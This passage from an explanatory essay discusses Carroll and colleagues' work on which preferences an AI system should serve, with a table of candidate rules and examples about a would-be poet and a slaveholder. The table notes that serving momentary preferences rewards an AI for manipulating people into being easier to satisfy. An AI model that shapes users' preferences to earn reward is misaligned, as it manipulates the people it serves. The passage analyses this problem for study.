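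To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. As their baseline, Carroll and colleagues use how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing, which they call the "natural reward evolution". They then compare eight rules for deciding which preferences an AI should serve, and find a flaw in each. The table gives six of the rules.

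| Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at the start | Holds people to views they might have outgrown |
| The person's at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Approves of any influence that wins the person over |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people do better than that |
| Those that someone has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose them |
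| All those the person could come to have | May allow the AI to do nothing at all |

The fourth rule resembles the design that tracks a comparison group. Carroll and colleagues note that natural development is "not guaranteed to be 'perfect'", so an AI that serves the preferences it produces cannot help people improve on them. The rule doesn't always prevent harmful influence either. In another of their examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would never become one without encouragement, and would hate the life if he did. An AI that served the preferences he would have had on his own would push him to become a poet.

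"Natural" here means only that this AI had no part in the change. Country B's development without the AI still includes the influence of whoever spread the rumour. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about persuasion, that its benefits depend on what it replaces, and much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading. The path without the AI is therefore a baseline for measuring the AI's influence. A designer who used it to judge whether a change was good would have to assume that everything else that shapes people's values shapes them well.

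The last rule in the table allows an action only if every version of the person would like the result at least as much as if the AI had done nothing. This avoids choosing between Bob's preferences before and after the change. But suppose an AI system could have persuaded a slaveholder in 1850 to free the people he held. The rule would have forbidden the attempt, because before the conversation he would have much preferred to keep them. A rule based on the preferences he would have had without the AI would also have favoured keeping them. Both rules leave out the enslaved people's preferences, because they count only those of the person the AI might change.
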